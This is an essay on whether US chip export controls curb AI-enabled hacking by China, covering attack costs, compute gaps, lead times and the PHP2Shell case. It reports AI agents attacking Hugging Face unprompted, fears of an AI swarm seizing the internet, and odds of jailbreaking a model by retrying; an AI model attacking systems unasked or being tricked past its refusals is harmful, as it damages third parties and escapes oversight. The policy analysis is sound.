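The chip-hours are upper bounds because the $168 is OpenAI's price for using the model, which presumably covers staff, research and profit as well as chips. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. If OpenAI sells below cost, or gets its chips for much less than the market rate, an attack could use more chip-hours than the table shows.

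The bound also assumes that the attacker uses chips as efficiently as OpenAI does. Sixty-one chip-hours over the median run of 15.4 hours averages about four chips, but one copy of a leading model may need a few dozen. OpenAI can average four chips per run because many customers can share each copy. An attacker who ran only one attack at a time on each group of 36 chips would use about 550 chip-hours per attack, and could therefore run only about 16,000 attacks a year on 1,000 chips.

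Costs also varied between runs. Constantin reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Using GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 would reduce the first row of the table to about 56,000 attacks. The total for the year depends on the average cost, which could be well above the median if a few runs were very expensive.

Prices are only a rough guide to how much chip capacity an attempt uses. A 100-million-token attempt cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The two Chinese models were weaker, but the seventyfold difference between Claude and DeepSeek must partly reflect how the companies set their prices and how efficiently their models run.

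Huang told Patel that Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, could do 50 times the work of Hopper, the H100's generation. Customers were paying only about three times as much to rent a Blackwell chip as a Hopper chip, so most of them probably don't get 50 times the work from the newer chip. If they did, Huang's argument that China can simply use more old chips would be hard to defend.

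Most of these attacks might also fail in the real world, because Zero Energy was easier to attack than a network with people defending it. As far as anyone has reported, China doesn't have GPT-6.2 Astra's weights. It does have Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose successful runs cost less but were on easier ranges.

### Paying for an American model

An attacker can also do without its own chips by paying an American company to run the model, as the group behind the 2025 attacks did with Claude. Whether this works depends mostly on how good the company's safeguards are.

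AI models seem to be getting better at refusing to help with hacking. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecurityWeek. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. In practice, a trick that fails once will often fail again, and the provider may close the account of a customer who keeps trying. An intrusion also has many steps, and the model could refuse at any of them.

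### What a limit on chips could prevent

A limit on chips would do almost nothing to prevent a few targeted attacks. A hundred attacks like those on Zero Energy would take about 6,100 chip-hours. Three dozen H100s could carry out all hundred in a week if they handled several at once, or in about two months if they handled one at a time.

Mass campaigns depend more on the supply of chips. Patel contrasted a thousand AI hackers with a million. At four H100s each, a thousand would need 4,000 chips, about 0.1% of China's stock. A million working at the same time would need about 4 million H100s, or a little over a million B200s. Four million H100s is close to the total number of chips China has and probably exceeds their combined processing power, so a limit on supply could matter at that scale.

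A million AI hackers working all year could make more than 500 million attempts, but it isn't clear what a government would do with that many. People would still have to choose the targets and use what the models stole. A government that is short of chips can also give its hackers priority, leaving companies and universities to absorb most of the shortage. A criminal gang can't do that, but it needs far fewer chips and can rent them.

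Chip limits can have their largest effect by slowing the training of new models. By the estimates above, training a model like Mythos takes between 50,000 and 500,000 H100s for three months, so a developer with three dozen could not do it. Halving China's compute might delay its next model by about three months, or less if distillation makes up some of the difference. A limit that began today would not remove access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public, but it could delay a Chinese model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra.

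## Whether restricting sales buys useful time

Patel's argument for restricting chip sales was that the United States could use a lead over China to protect itself before China had the same hacking ability. Four things have to be true for this to work:

1. Restricting sales widens the gap between American and Chinese compute.
2. A wider gap gives the United States a longer lead.
3. Companies and agencies use the lead to repair their software.
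4. The extra security is worth more than the sales and influence that the United States gives up.

Someone could accept the first two and still oppose the restriction, since even a year's lead is worth little if nobody installs the patches.

### How far restrictions widen the compute gap

The United States already has several times as much compute as China. Dan Wang's article *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts the ratio at roughly seven to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine to one, close to Patel's figure of ten to one.

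Export controls are only part of the reason Chinese developers are short of compute. Brookings says that a lack of money also limits how much compute they have, especially at startups. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. If Washington lifted every restriction, American companies would probably still have far more chips than Chinese ones.

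*Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026, estimates how much difference policy could make by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In one, President Trump strikes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent chips through the big American cloud companies. In the other, his administration and Congress crack down on smuggling and renting and withdraw the licences for H200 sales.

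| American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals and supervised renting | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from 6 to 12. China would have about 40% less compute that year than in the first scenario, assuming the American total stays the same. By 2030, the gap depends at least as much on how much Chinese factories produce as on how strictly US officials enforce the restrictions. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled outcome between the two scenarios is most likely, partly because the US government fears Chinese retaliation.

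Nobody outside China seems sure how many chips those factories make. When Patel asked how many Huawei had shipped, Huang said "a ton", then "millions", and added that this was far more than Anthropic had. Patel replied that chips also need fast memory to keep them supplied with data, and he thought the older memory available to Huawei might be almost ten times slower than the newest kind. Huang answered that Huawei is a networking company and can link more chips together. That would help, but it requires making more chips, and AEI estimates that as few as 20% of the most advanced chips the factory makes may work. So Huawei could well be shipping millions of chips and still be unable to replace what Nvidia would have sold.

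### Smuggled and rented chips

Some restricted chips reach China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power are there. If each drew as much power as an H100, there would be up to 1.2 million of them. CSIS expected China to have 4.6 million AI chips of all kinds by the end of 2025, so that many smuggled chips would be a large share of the total.

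The public evidence of smuggling comes from trade statistics. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made, so only China's figures count a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia as trade between the two. The mismatch doesn't measure smuggling by itself, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. The prices are more suspicious, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what an AI server costs. Nanos and colleagues put the total value of these servers at $11 billion or more in 2026.

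That figure leaves out renting, which was mostly legal. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. He points out that the US government had largely chosen this arrangement. A sales restriction that still allowed renting would have moved many of the chips to another country, where Chinese developers could have kept using them.

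In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close the route, and companies reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for some data centres. However, a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

Restrictions can probably widen the compute gap over the next year or two, but only if they cover smuggling and renting as well as sales. By 2030, the effect could be anything from modest to very large.

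### How many months the United States is ahead

Most current estimates put the American lead at four to nine months. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran nine benchmarks itself. Other estimates are judgements, including the one from former national security adviser Jake Sullivan in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

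| Source | What it covers | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability of the best models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| The Harvard Crimson | Sullivan's view, October 2026 | About 6 months |
| Freedom Frequency | Wang's view, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of open-weight models, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

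The lead in hacking depends on the test, so it is harder to measure than the table suggests. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, according to NIST, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But on The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. No model had completed it before April. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern on another set of long attacks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on that set at the end of 2025, closed American models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 reached that point by the summer. Irregular thinks the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks.

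The November crackdown led some writers to expect a longer lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months, and Parekh describes it as growing to nine months from a range of three to six. These figures are better read as forecasts than as measurements, because any Chinese model released in November was mostly trained before the new rules could affect it.

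### Whether a wider gap means a longer lead

By the rough formula above, with the same growth rates, a gap of 6 gives a lead of just under nine months and a gap of 12 gives a lead of a year. In 2027, strict enforcement would therefore gain about two and a half months over Rhodium Group's other scenario. In 2030, it would gain about six months if Chinese production grew slowly and about two and a half months if production grew quickly.

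Those gains may be underestimates, because strict enforcement would also slow the growth of China's compute, and the formula is sensitive to that growth rate. If China's stock doubled each year instead of quadrupling, a gap of 12 would mean a lead of almost 17 months.

But they may also be too high, because individual developers train the models, and each has only part of its country's chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave this as a reason for expecting America to be only three to six months ahead with five times the compute. By its figures, OpenAI had 5 to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Putting 3.5 into the formula gives a lead of six months, which is close to the measured lead.

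China could therefore partly offset a restriction by concentrating its chips. At a gap of 12 to 1, it would hold about 8% of the two countries' combined compute. A single project with all of that compute would have roughly the share that the AI Futures Project assigned to OpenAI. Beijing is unlikely to do this because it would leave no compute for any other Chinese company or university, but it could concentrate some of its compute on a model it considered important to national security.

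RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a related argument that the controls can more easily hold back a whole industry than stop an individual training run, so a strong Chinese model doesn't prove they have failed. It says the controls have imposed costs that substantially slowed China's progress. This is a reasonable defence of controls in general, but it helps less when the concern is hacking, because a single training run can produce a model that anyone can download.

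Copying may weaken the link between compute and lead time even more. If Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American models, they will tend to stay a certain distance behind however many chips they have. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips and espionage, but they single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is relatively fixable. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and according to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak results on exploits lend some support to that. Those results could well come from a model that had copied Claude's general ability without its full skill, but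 they are also consistent with no copying at all.

Even the strongest advocates of chip controls don't rely on them alone. In *2028*, Anthropic argues that America's task is largely to avoid squandering its advantage, and that it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against both distillation and the evasion of export controls. The formula gives a lead of about 12 months for strict enforcement. At the same growth rates, the United States would need 144 times as much compute as China to get a 24-month lead from compute alone. The longer lead would therefore have to come mostly from slower Chinese growth or from protecting American models.

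Restricting chips probably does lengthen the lead, then, but by a few months more than by years.

### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing is the main example of a company trying to use its lead for defence. Anthropic started it in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. Patel spoke of holding the model back for a month.

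Defenders had about six months before a comparable Chinese model appeared. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, noted that it reached a level on Epoch AI's general index that an American model had first passed on 23 April.

Software makers used those months to fix flaws, and by early November they were doing so at record rates. The totals include flaws that other tools and people found, so they don't show how many Glasswing fixed, but the project probably contributed to the increase.

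Users are the slower part. A patch protects nobody until somebody installs it, and that can take a long time even after a public warning. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows that American spies had been using. In May the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to lock up computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. NotPetya used it again in June, more than three months after the patch. (NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so patching alone wouldn't have stopped it.)

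The AI attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026 also exploited old weaknesses. The victims had not fixed them despite already having had time, in some cases presumably years, so it isn't clear that a longer American lead would have helped.

Publishing a patch can temporarily make organisations that are slow to install it less safe, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Mythos Preview could turn such a flaw into a working attack in hours. A project that produces thousands of patches therefore protects people who install them promptly but puts everyone else at greater risk.

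A made-up example shows how a few extra months might help. Suppose software makers need three months to find and fix a flaw, and half of the remaining users install the patch every two months after that. If the rival catches up after four months, 71% of users are still exposed. Under the formula, doubling the compute gap adds 3.3 months to the lead, which reduces the figure to 23%. A further 3.3 months reduces it to 7%. The same extension therefore protects many more users when the lead is short, and the current lead in hacking is fairly short. But if a tenth of the machines never get patched, as might be true of old hospital equipment or factory controllers, no lead will bring exposure below 10%.

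The example also assumes that somebody is using the lead for defence, which chip controls don't require. Anthropic chose to hold its model back, but a company that released a similar model to everyone on the first day would have given attackers and defenders access at the same time. As AISI notes, the lead helps defenders who have access to the best closed models, which most organisations did not have in April.

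Restricting chip sales would be easier to justify with a plan for using the time gained, including who gets early access, who pays volunteers to fix free software, and who makes hospitals and power companies install the fixes. Without such a plan, the claim that restriction would gain useful time is probably the weakest part of the argument for it.

### Huang's case for selling

Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November 2026, after he resigned earlier that month, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week*. His argument therefore still represents the company's position.

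Huang's argument begins with the Chinese market, the second largest in the world for computing. He accepts that Nvidia might lose there, but he objects to giving up the market without competing for it: "If we lose it, we lose it. But why do we concede it?"

When Nvidia leaves, Chinese chipmakers get its customers and use the revenue to develop better chips. Huang told Patel that the policy had already accelerated China's chip industry and forced Chinese AI developers to concentrate on domestic designs. He pointed to Huawei's record year and to the number of Chinese chip companies that had gone public, and Patel conceded both facts.

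Huang worries that Chinese chips will spread along with Chinese models because China is the largest contributor of open models. Until now, these models have mostly run on Nvidia's hardware. If the next ones ran best on Huawei's, the United States would be left with closed models on American hardware while the open ones ran on Chinese hardware. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first.

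He cited telecoms as a precedent, saying policies like the ones Patel favoured had driven the American industry out of most of the world, to the point where the country no longer controls its own telecommunications. He didn't say which policies he meant. Lucent, once the largest American maker of telephone equipment, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006 after the telecoms boom collapsed, and export controls were not the main reason. So telecoms shows how hard it is to rebuild a lost industry, but it is a poor example of export controls destroying one.

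Patel first replied that Tesla and Apple had sold in China without locking in their customers. Huang answered that a driver can easily change car brands, but changing computing systems takes an enormous amount of time and effort. He cited x86 and Arm, two chip designs that have remained widely used for decades largely because so much software depends on them.

Huang is right that chips are harder to switch than cars. But the largest AI developers, who matter most for training a dangerous model, have the engineers to move between chips, as Anthropic has shown. Lock-in is more plausible for a small company that downloads a model and wants it to work straight away. Patel thought Nvidia's engineers could solve that problem too, for instance by distilling a popular Chinese model into a version that suits Nvidia's chips. He also doubted that Huawei's exports would sell, because if Huawei stayed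 at 7 nanometres while Nvidia moved to 1.6, a model would have to be extraordinarily well adapted to Huawei's chips to make them the better purchase. Huang replied that architecture and software matter much more than transistor size, and that China won't stay at 7 nanometres.

Chinese developers could also stay on American hardware by renting it instead of buying it. A developer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia writes the same software as one who owns them in Shanghai, but Washington can cut off only the renter's access. Supervised renting would therefore preserve much of what Huang wants, but it would still supply compute, which is why the gap shrinks in Rhodium Group's first scenario.

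### Whether Nvidia's chips can be both better and replaceable

Patel also replied that Huang was contradicting himself, since Nvidia's chips can't be both far better than Huawei's and fully replaceable by them. If Huawei's chips could replace Nvidia's, it is hard to see why Nvidia would win the market.

Huang answered that people take the only choice they have when there is no better one. That explains why Chinese companies buy from Huawei, but not why withholding Nvidia's chips would make no difference to what those companies can do. Both claims can be true only if Nvidia's advantage is convenience rather than compute, and Huang did say at one point that the chips were better because they were easier to program. But easier programming would still help researchers build models sooner.

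Most of this disagreement goes away if China can replace only part of the compute it is denied. Suppose that for every 100 units the United States withholds, China replaces 60 with home-made, smuggled or rented chips. The ban then takes away 40 units and Huawei gains a lot of business, so both men have a point. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would leave China with about 40% less compute in 2027, even after counting what Huawei can make. On that estimate, replacement is far from complete for now, though Huang may still be right about 2035.

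### Whether controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

The evidence that export controls helped Huawei is mostly circumstantial. The company's record year came after the restrictions, and Parekh cites a New York Times report that it is now central to China's AI effort, after Trump tried to cripple it in his first term. Still, Huawei would surely have sold fewer AI chips if Chinese customers had been able to buy Nvidia's best chips.

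Chinese manufacturers can sell more chips without advancing technically, however. US restrictions on chip sales give them more customers, while restrictions on chipmaking machines limit what they can supply. Huawei can have a record year because demand is so high, even as its supplier, SMIC, struggles to make advanced chips at a reasonable cost. RAND judges that the two restrictions together have slowed China's progress in both semiconductors and AI, though it also criticizes American officials for acting too late in several cases.

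Nobody can observe what China would have done without controls. Beijing wants self-reliance for its own reasons, and Rhodium Group describes it as trying to stop using American chips even when it could buy them. If so, selling more chips to China wouldn't necessarily stop Huawei from growing. Nvidia might get a few more years of revenue from Chinese customers while their government told them to stop buying its chips.

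If Huang is completely right that restriction makes Chinese production grow quickly and that selling would have kept it slow, the relevant comparison in the table is between strict enforcement with fast growth and deals with slow growth. The gap in 2030 is 5 in both cases, so on these estimates restriction would leave the United States no worse off in relative compute by 2030, and better off in the years before. The United States would still lose in other ways, because Nvidia would have less revenue to spend on research, Huawei would be a stronger exporter, and Washington would have nothing left to withhold.

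Whether the security gained outweighs the drawbacks of restricting sales depends a good deal on how soon one expects the danger. Patel was worried about the next few years, so a policy that works until 2030 would address his concern. If hacking ability keeps improving for decades, a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s is a serious drawback of restriction. If software makers fix most of the old flaws in the next few years and the danger then falls, the early years matter more.

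### Slowing down without losing the lead

A newer argument for restricting chip sales is more about giving American companies time to be careful than about stopping Chinese hackers. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. If this becomes fast enough to be dangerous, the United States might want to slow down, but it may feel unable to unless China slows down too. Withholding chips is one way to slow China without its agreement.

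In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI progress has accelerated sharply since the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels would allow researchers to make them much safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates his plan to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls.

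On this argument, the lead over China has to be at least as long as the slowdown. A lead of six to nine months would be too short for a slowdown of one or two years. By the formula, strict enforcement would extend the lead to about a year in 2027, just enough for a one-year slowdown. A two-year slowdown would require China to agree to it, or to grow much more slowly than it has.

A pause in American AI development can also use up the lead. Defenders' time to prepare for a given hacking ability starts when an American company reaches it and ends when a Chinese company does. If American companies pause after reaching that ability, the pause doesn't shorten this time and might lengthen it. But they will then reach the next level later, leaving defenders less time to prepare for it before a Chinese company catches up. A government that wants to use the same lead for both patching and pausing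 should check that it is long enough.

Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is in compute, not models, and he puts the compute lead at several years. He estimates that a lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. It could therefore match the rival's speed with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. This supports export controls, since they protect the advantage he relies on. But he warns that the lead in models is close to illusory while China can steal their weights or distil them, and he says the labs are not on track to secure themselves against a foreign government.

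Others think a slowdown needs less help from controls. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If copying explains much of China's progress, the gap would close more slowly than people fear. Abu Baker argues that the existing lead is enough for a pause of about a month. Both arguments suggest that, at least for a short pause, the claim that America can slow down "only if" chip controls slow China is too strong.

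Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down at all. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead rather than demonstrating it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The second question is a problem for anyone who mainly fears cyberattacks, because a government that expects to fall permanently behind has more reason to steal American models and less reason to restrain its hackers.

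AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that Washington should seriously pursue reciprocal Chinese restraint before it pauses anything. Whether chip controls make that easier depends on how Washington uses them. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. This threat works only if China can avoid the penalty by agreeing. Amodei wants the agreement and the controls together, but hasn't made clear what China would get in return.

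## Why the same chips and models serve attack and defence

A shortage of chips would slow China's defenders as well as its hackers, because both do much of the same work with the same tools. Both look for flaws in software and check whether an attacker could exploit them. A defender then fixes the flaw, while a hacker uses it to break in. Whether restricting chip sales makes anyone safer therefore depends partly on which group benefits more from extra compute.

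### Chips, models and flaws

AI is dual-use at three levels: the chip, the model that runs on it, and the flaw that the model finds.

AI chips can run many kinds of workload. Huang told Patel that Nvidia's chips handle molecular dynamics, fluid dynamics and particle physics as well as AI. An inspector can count the chips in a shipment and measure their speed, but can't tell from the hardware whether it will be used to search a bank's software for flaws on the bank's behalf or to attack the bank. The buyer's identity is better evidence, since an army hacking unit and a hospital would probably use the chips differently. But the hospital could resell the chips or rent them out without the port inspectors knowing.

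Inspectors have to keep checking after the sale to know how chips are being used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to police an international halt on some kinds of AI research. On chips that their owners have declared, inspectors could review training runs, monitor what people ask models to do, or allow only approved models to run. Scher warns that some of the 28 methods aren't ready to use. Allowing only approved models would also do little about hacking, because an approved programming model can be used to attack as well as defend.

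A defender and a hacker can both ask a model to find a flaw in a program and prove that it is dangerous by writing a working exploit, so the user's purpose is unclear from the request alone. Defenders want the exploit because it helps them decide what to fix first. A user's later requests might make the purpose clear, but no company sees those when people run an open-weight model themselves.

A programmer can use a report of a software flaw to repair it, and a hacker can use the same report to attack. The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. Because the details of a flaw are information, a researcher can send them by email, so there may be no sale to inspect.

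The closer a chip or model is to being used in an attack, the easier it is to tell its purpose and the harder it is to control. A government can stop a shipment of chips at the border long before it knows what they will be used for. Once someone is using a software flaw to break into a hospital, the purpose is obvious, but it is too late to withhold the technology.

### Which side gains more from better AI

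Defenders have several advantages. They can search their own source code for flaws before releasing a program, and they don't need to hide what they are doing. They also know how their systems fit together, which an attacker has to work out. A single patch can protect everyone who installs it from any attack that uses the flaw.

Huang is optimistic. He told Patel he was delighted that AI can find bugs, which he called "what AI is supposed to do." He imagines thousands of guard agents around each powerful AI, built by an ecosystem of security startups that he said needs open models. Many of those models come from China, and he didn't want the United States to stifle them.

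The pessimistic argument is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix all of them. Fixing flaws is also slower than finding them, and AI speeds up fixing less. A hacker can retry an exploit that crashes nine times out of ten, but a maintainer who releases a faulty patch can break other people's websites.

A made-up example shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a program has 50 flaws. Defenders find and fix each one with probability d, and an attacker independently finds each one with probability a. The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one working flaw is:

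1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^50

| Defenders fix | Attacker finds | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 92% |
| 90% | 10% | 39% |
| 90% | 50% | 92% |
| 99% | 50% | 22% |
| 99% | 100% | 39% |

If better AI raises the share of flaws that defenders fix from 50% to 90%, and the share that an attacker finds from 10% to 50%, the attacker is as likely to succeed as before. But if defenders fix 99%, even an attacker who finds every flaw is much less likely to succeed than in either of those cases. Better AI may therefore favour defenders in the long run, provided that they fix nearly every flaw and users install the patches. The transition from 50% to 99% could be dangerous.

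The example is too pessimistic in one respect. Different searchers tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first can remove most of those an attacker's model would have found. But new versions of a program bring new flaws, which makes the example too optimistic as well.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. In October 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server. Defenders using AI had found the flaws first.

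PHP limits how much memory each request can use. If a request reached that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Auditors found the problem in 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in years. Mihail Kirov, one of the auditors, recalls in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that he reported two problems in that part of the code, and that the audit recorded one of them as only a crash.

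According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer fixing one of the audit's findings noticed signs of the deeper memory problem, but nobody could turn it into an attack. Every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

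In July 2026 the security company Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme for free software. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif's researchers worked with GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve days after starting, Calif reported an attack that worked without a password. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it about two weeks later. Kirov points out that the cost of examining the code had fallen, although the code hadn't changed in two years.

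PHP's developers had known about the memory flaw since 2024 but gave it low priority because they saw no way to exploit it. The working attack made it the foundation's top security priority and got it fixed. This is a problem for any policy that would allow "defensive" models that find flaws but forbid "offensive" ones that exploit them, because a model that refused to write exploits might have left this flaw a low priority.

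The repair took ten weeks. Pearlman reports that it changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The people doing it were also handling a large number of other reports. Since July, more than 100 of those had turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member must read each one and try to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. The team is a small group of volunteers and contractors, so more chips would speed up the sending of reports more than the team's responses.

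The maintainers shared the fix early with large hosting companies and software distributors, who agreed to keep it secret until everyone was ready. It stayed secret until two days before the planned release. The timeline below draws on Moussouris's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which records attacks on the company's own decoy servers.

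| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Security researchers see the first attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin to circulate online, and PHP later brings its release forward by a day |
| Half an hour after PHP's announcement | Calif posts a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The distributor Chainguard publishes software containing the fix, more than six hours early |
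| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise sees the first scan for vulnerable servers |
| Later on 21 October | PHP releases the patches |
| 28 October, 05:14 | An attack on a GreyNoise decoy succeeds for the first time |

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended publishing early by saying that attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation disagreed and said it had found no working exploit in public. Both may be right, because an attacker could have had a private one. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) notes that Amazon also saw some exploitation before the release, and suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may well have been true in August, but by mid-October at least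 some attackers knew about the flaws before most defenders could install a patch.

A good model needs little information to find a flaw. Lorenc says that after a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, his team used a leading model to find the same flaws that night. Moussouris, a specialist in how researchers disclose flaws, concludes that a hint is itself a disclosure "in skilled hands". If so, small groups will find it harder to keep a flaw secret for ten weeks.

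The mass attack that many people expected hadn't come by late October. GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses by 28 October, but only two had succeeded against its decoys, both from the same address. The next day, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) put GreyNoise's count of successes at six or more.

In a more serious reported attack, the security company Dream said a suspected Chinese group had used the PHP flaws to break into servers affiliated with the US government. The group had adapted its exploit to one vendor's firewall and combined it with a separate Linux flaw to gain full control. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attackers had help from AI and took over 25 servers. If Dream is right, AI helped both defenders and attackers with the same flaw within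 about three months. A ban on chip sales would probably not have prevented such a small operation.

Whittaker credits the secrecy with preventing a wave of attacks, but also thinks the internet was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins is weak evidence that it had, because large hosting companies got the fix in advance and may have prevented the attacks people feared.

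On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Defenders came out ahead in October mostly because they started ten weeks earlier and the exploit was hard to write. They can rely less on that difficulty when attackers have a good model.

### What a shortage of chips does to defenders

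Searching widely used software for flaws doesn't take many chips. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, which would rent ten H100s for about a month at October's price. The search also only has to be done once, because people in any country can use the resulting patches. A website owner in Shanghai could install the PHP patch on the same day as one in Chicago, whichever country's chips were used to find the flaw.

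Other defensive work needs more compute. American companies won't search the private software of a Chinese hospital or power company for flaws, so those organisations would have to do it themselves. Networks also need constant guarding, so a country short of chips could run fewer of Huang's guard agents. The shortage would probably affect hospitals before it affected the government's hackers.

The effects would extend beyond China, because Chinese researchers find flaws in software that everyone uses. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company privately reported Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a free logging tool used in a vast number of programs worldwide. The tool's American-based maintainers could then fix it. If a shortage of chips had kept such researchers from working, Americans would have been less safe.

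But China's government also wants to know about such flaws. It suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company because the company failed to tell it promptly about Log4Shell. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required technology companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, which may be well before a patch exists. Giving Chinese researchers more compute could therefore lead to more fixes that benefit everyone, while also supplying Chinese spies with more zero-days.

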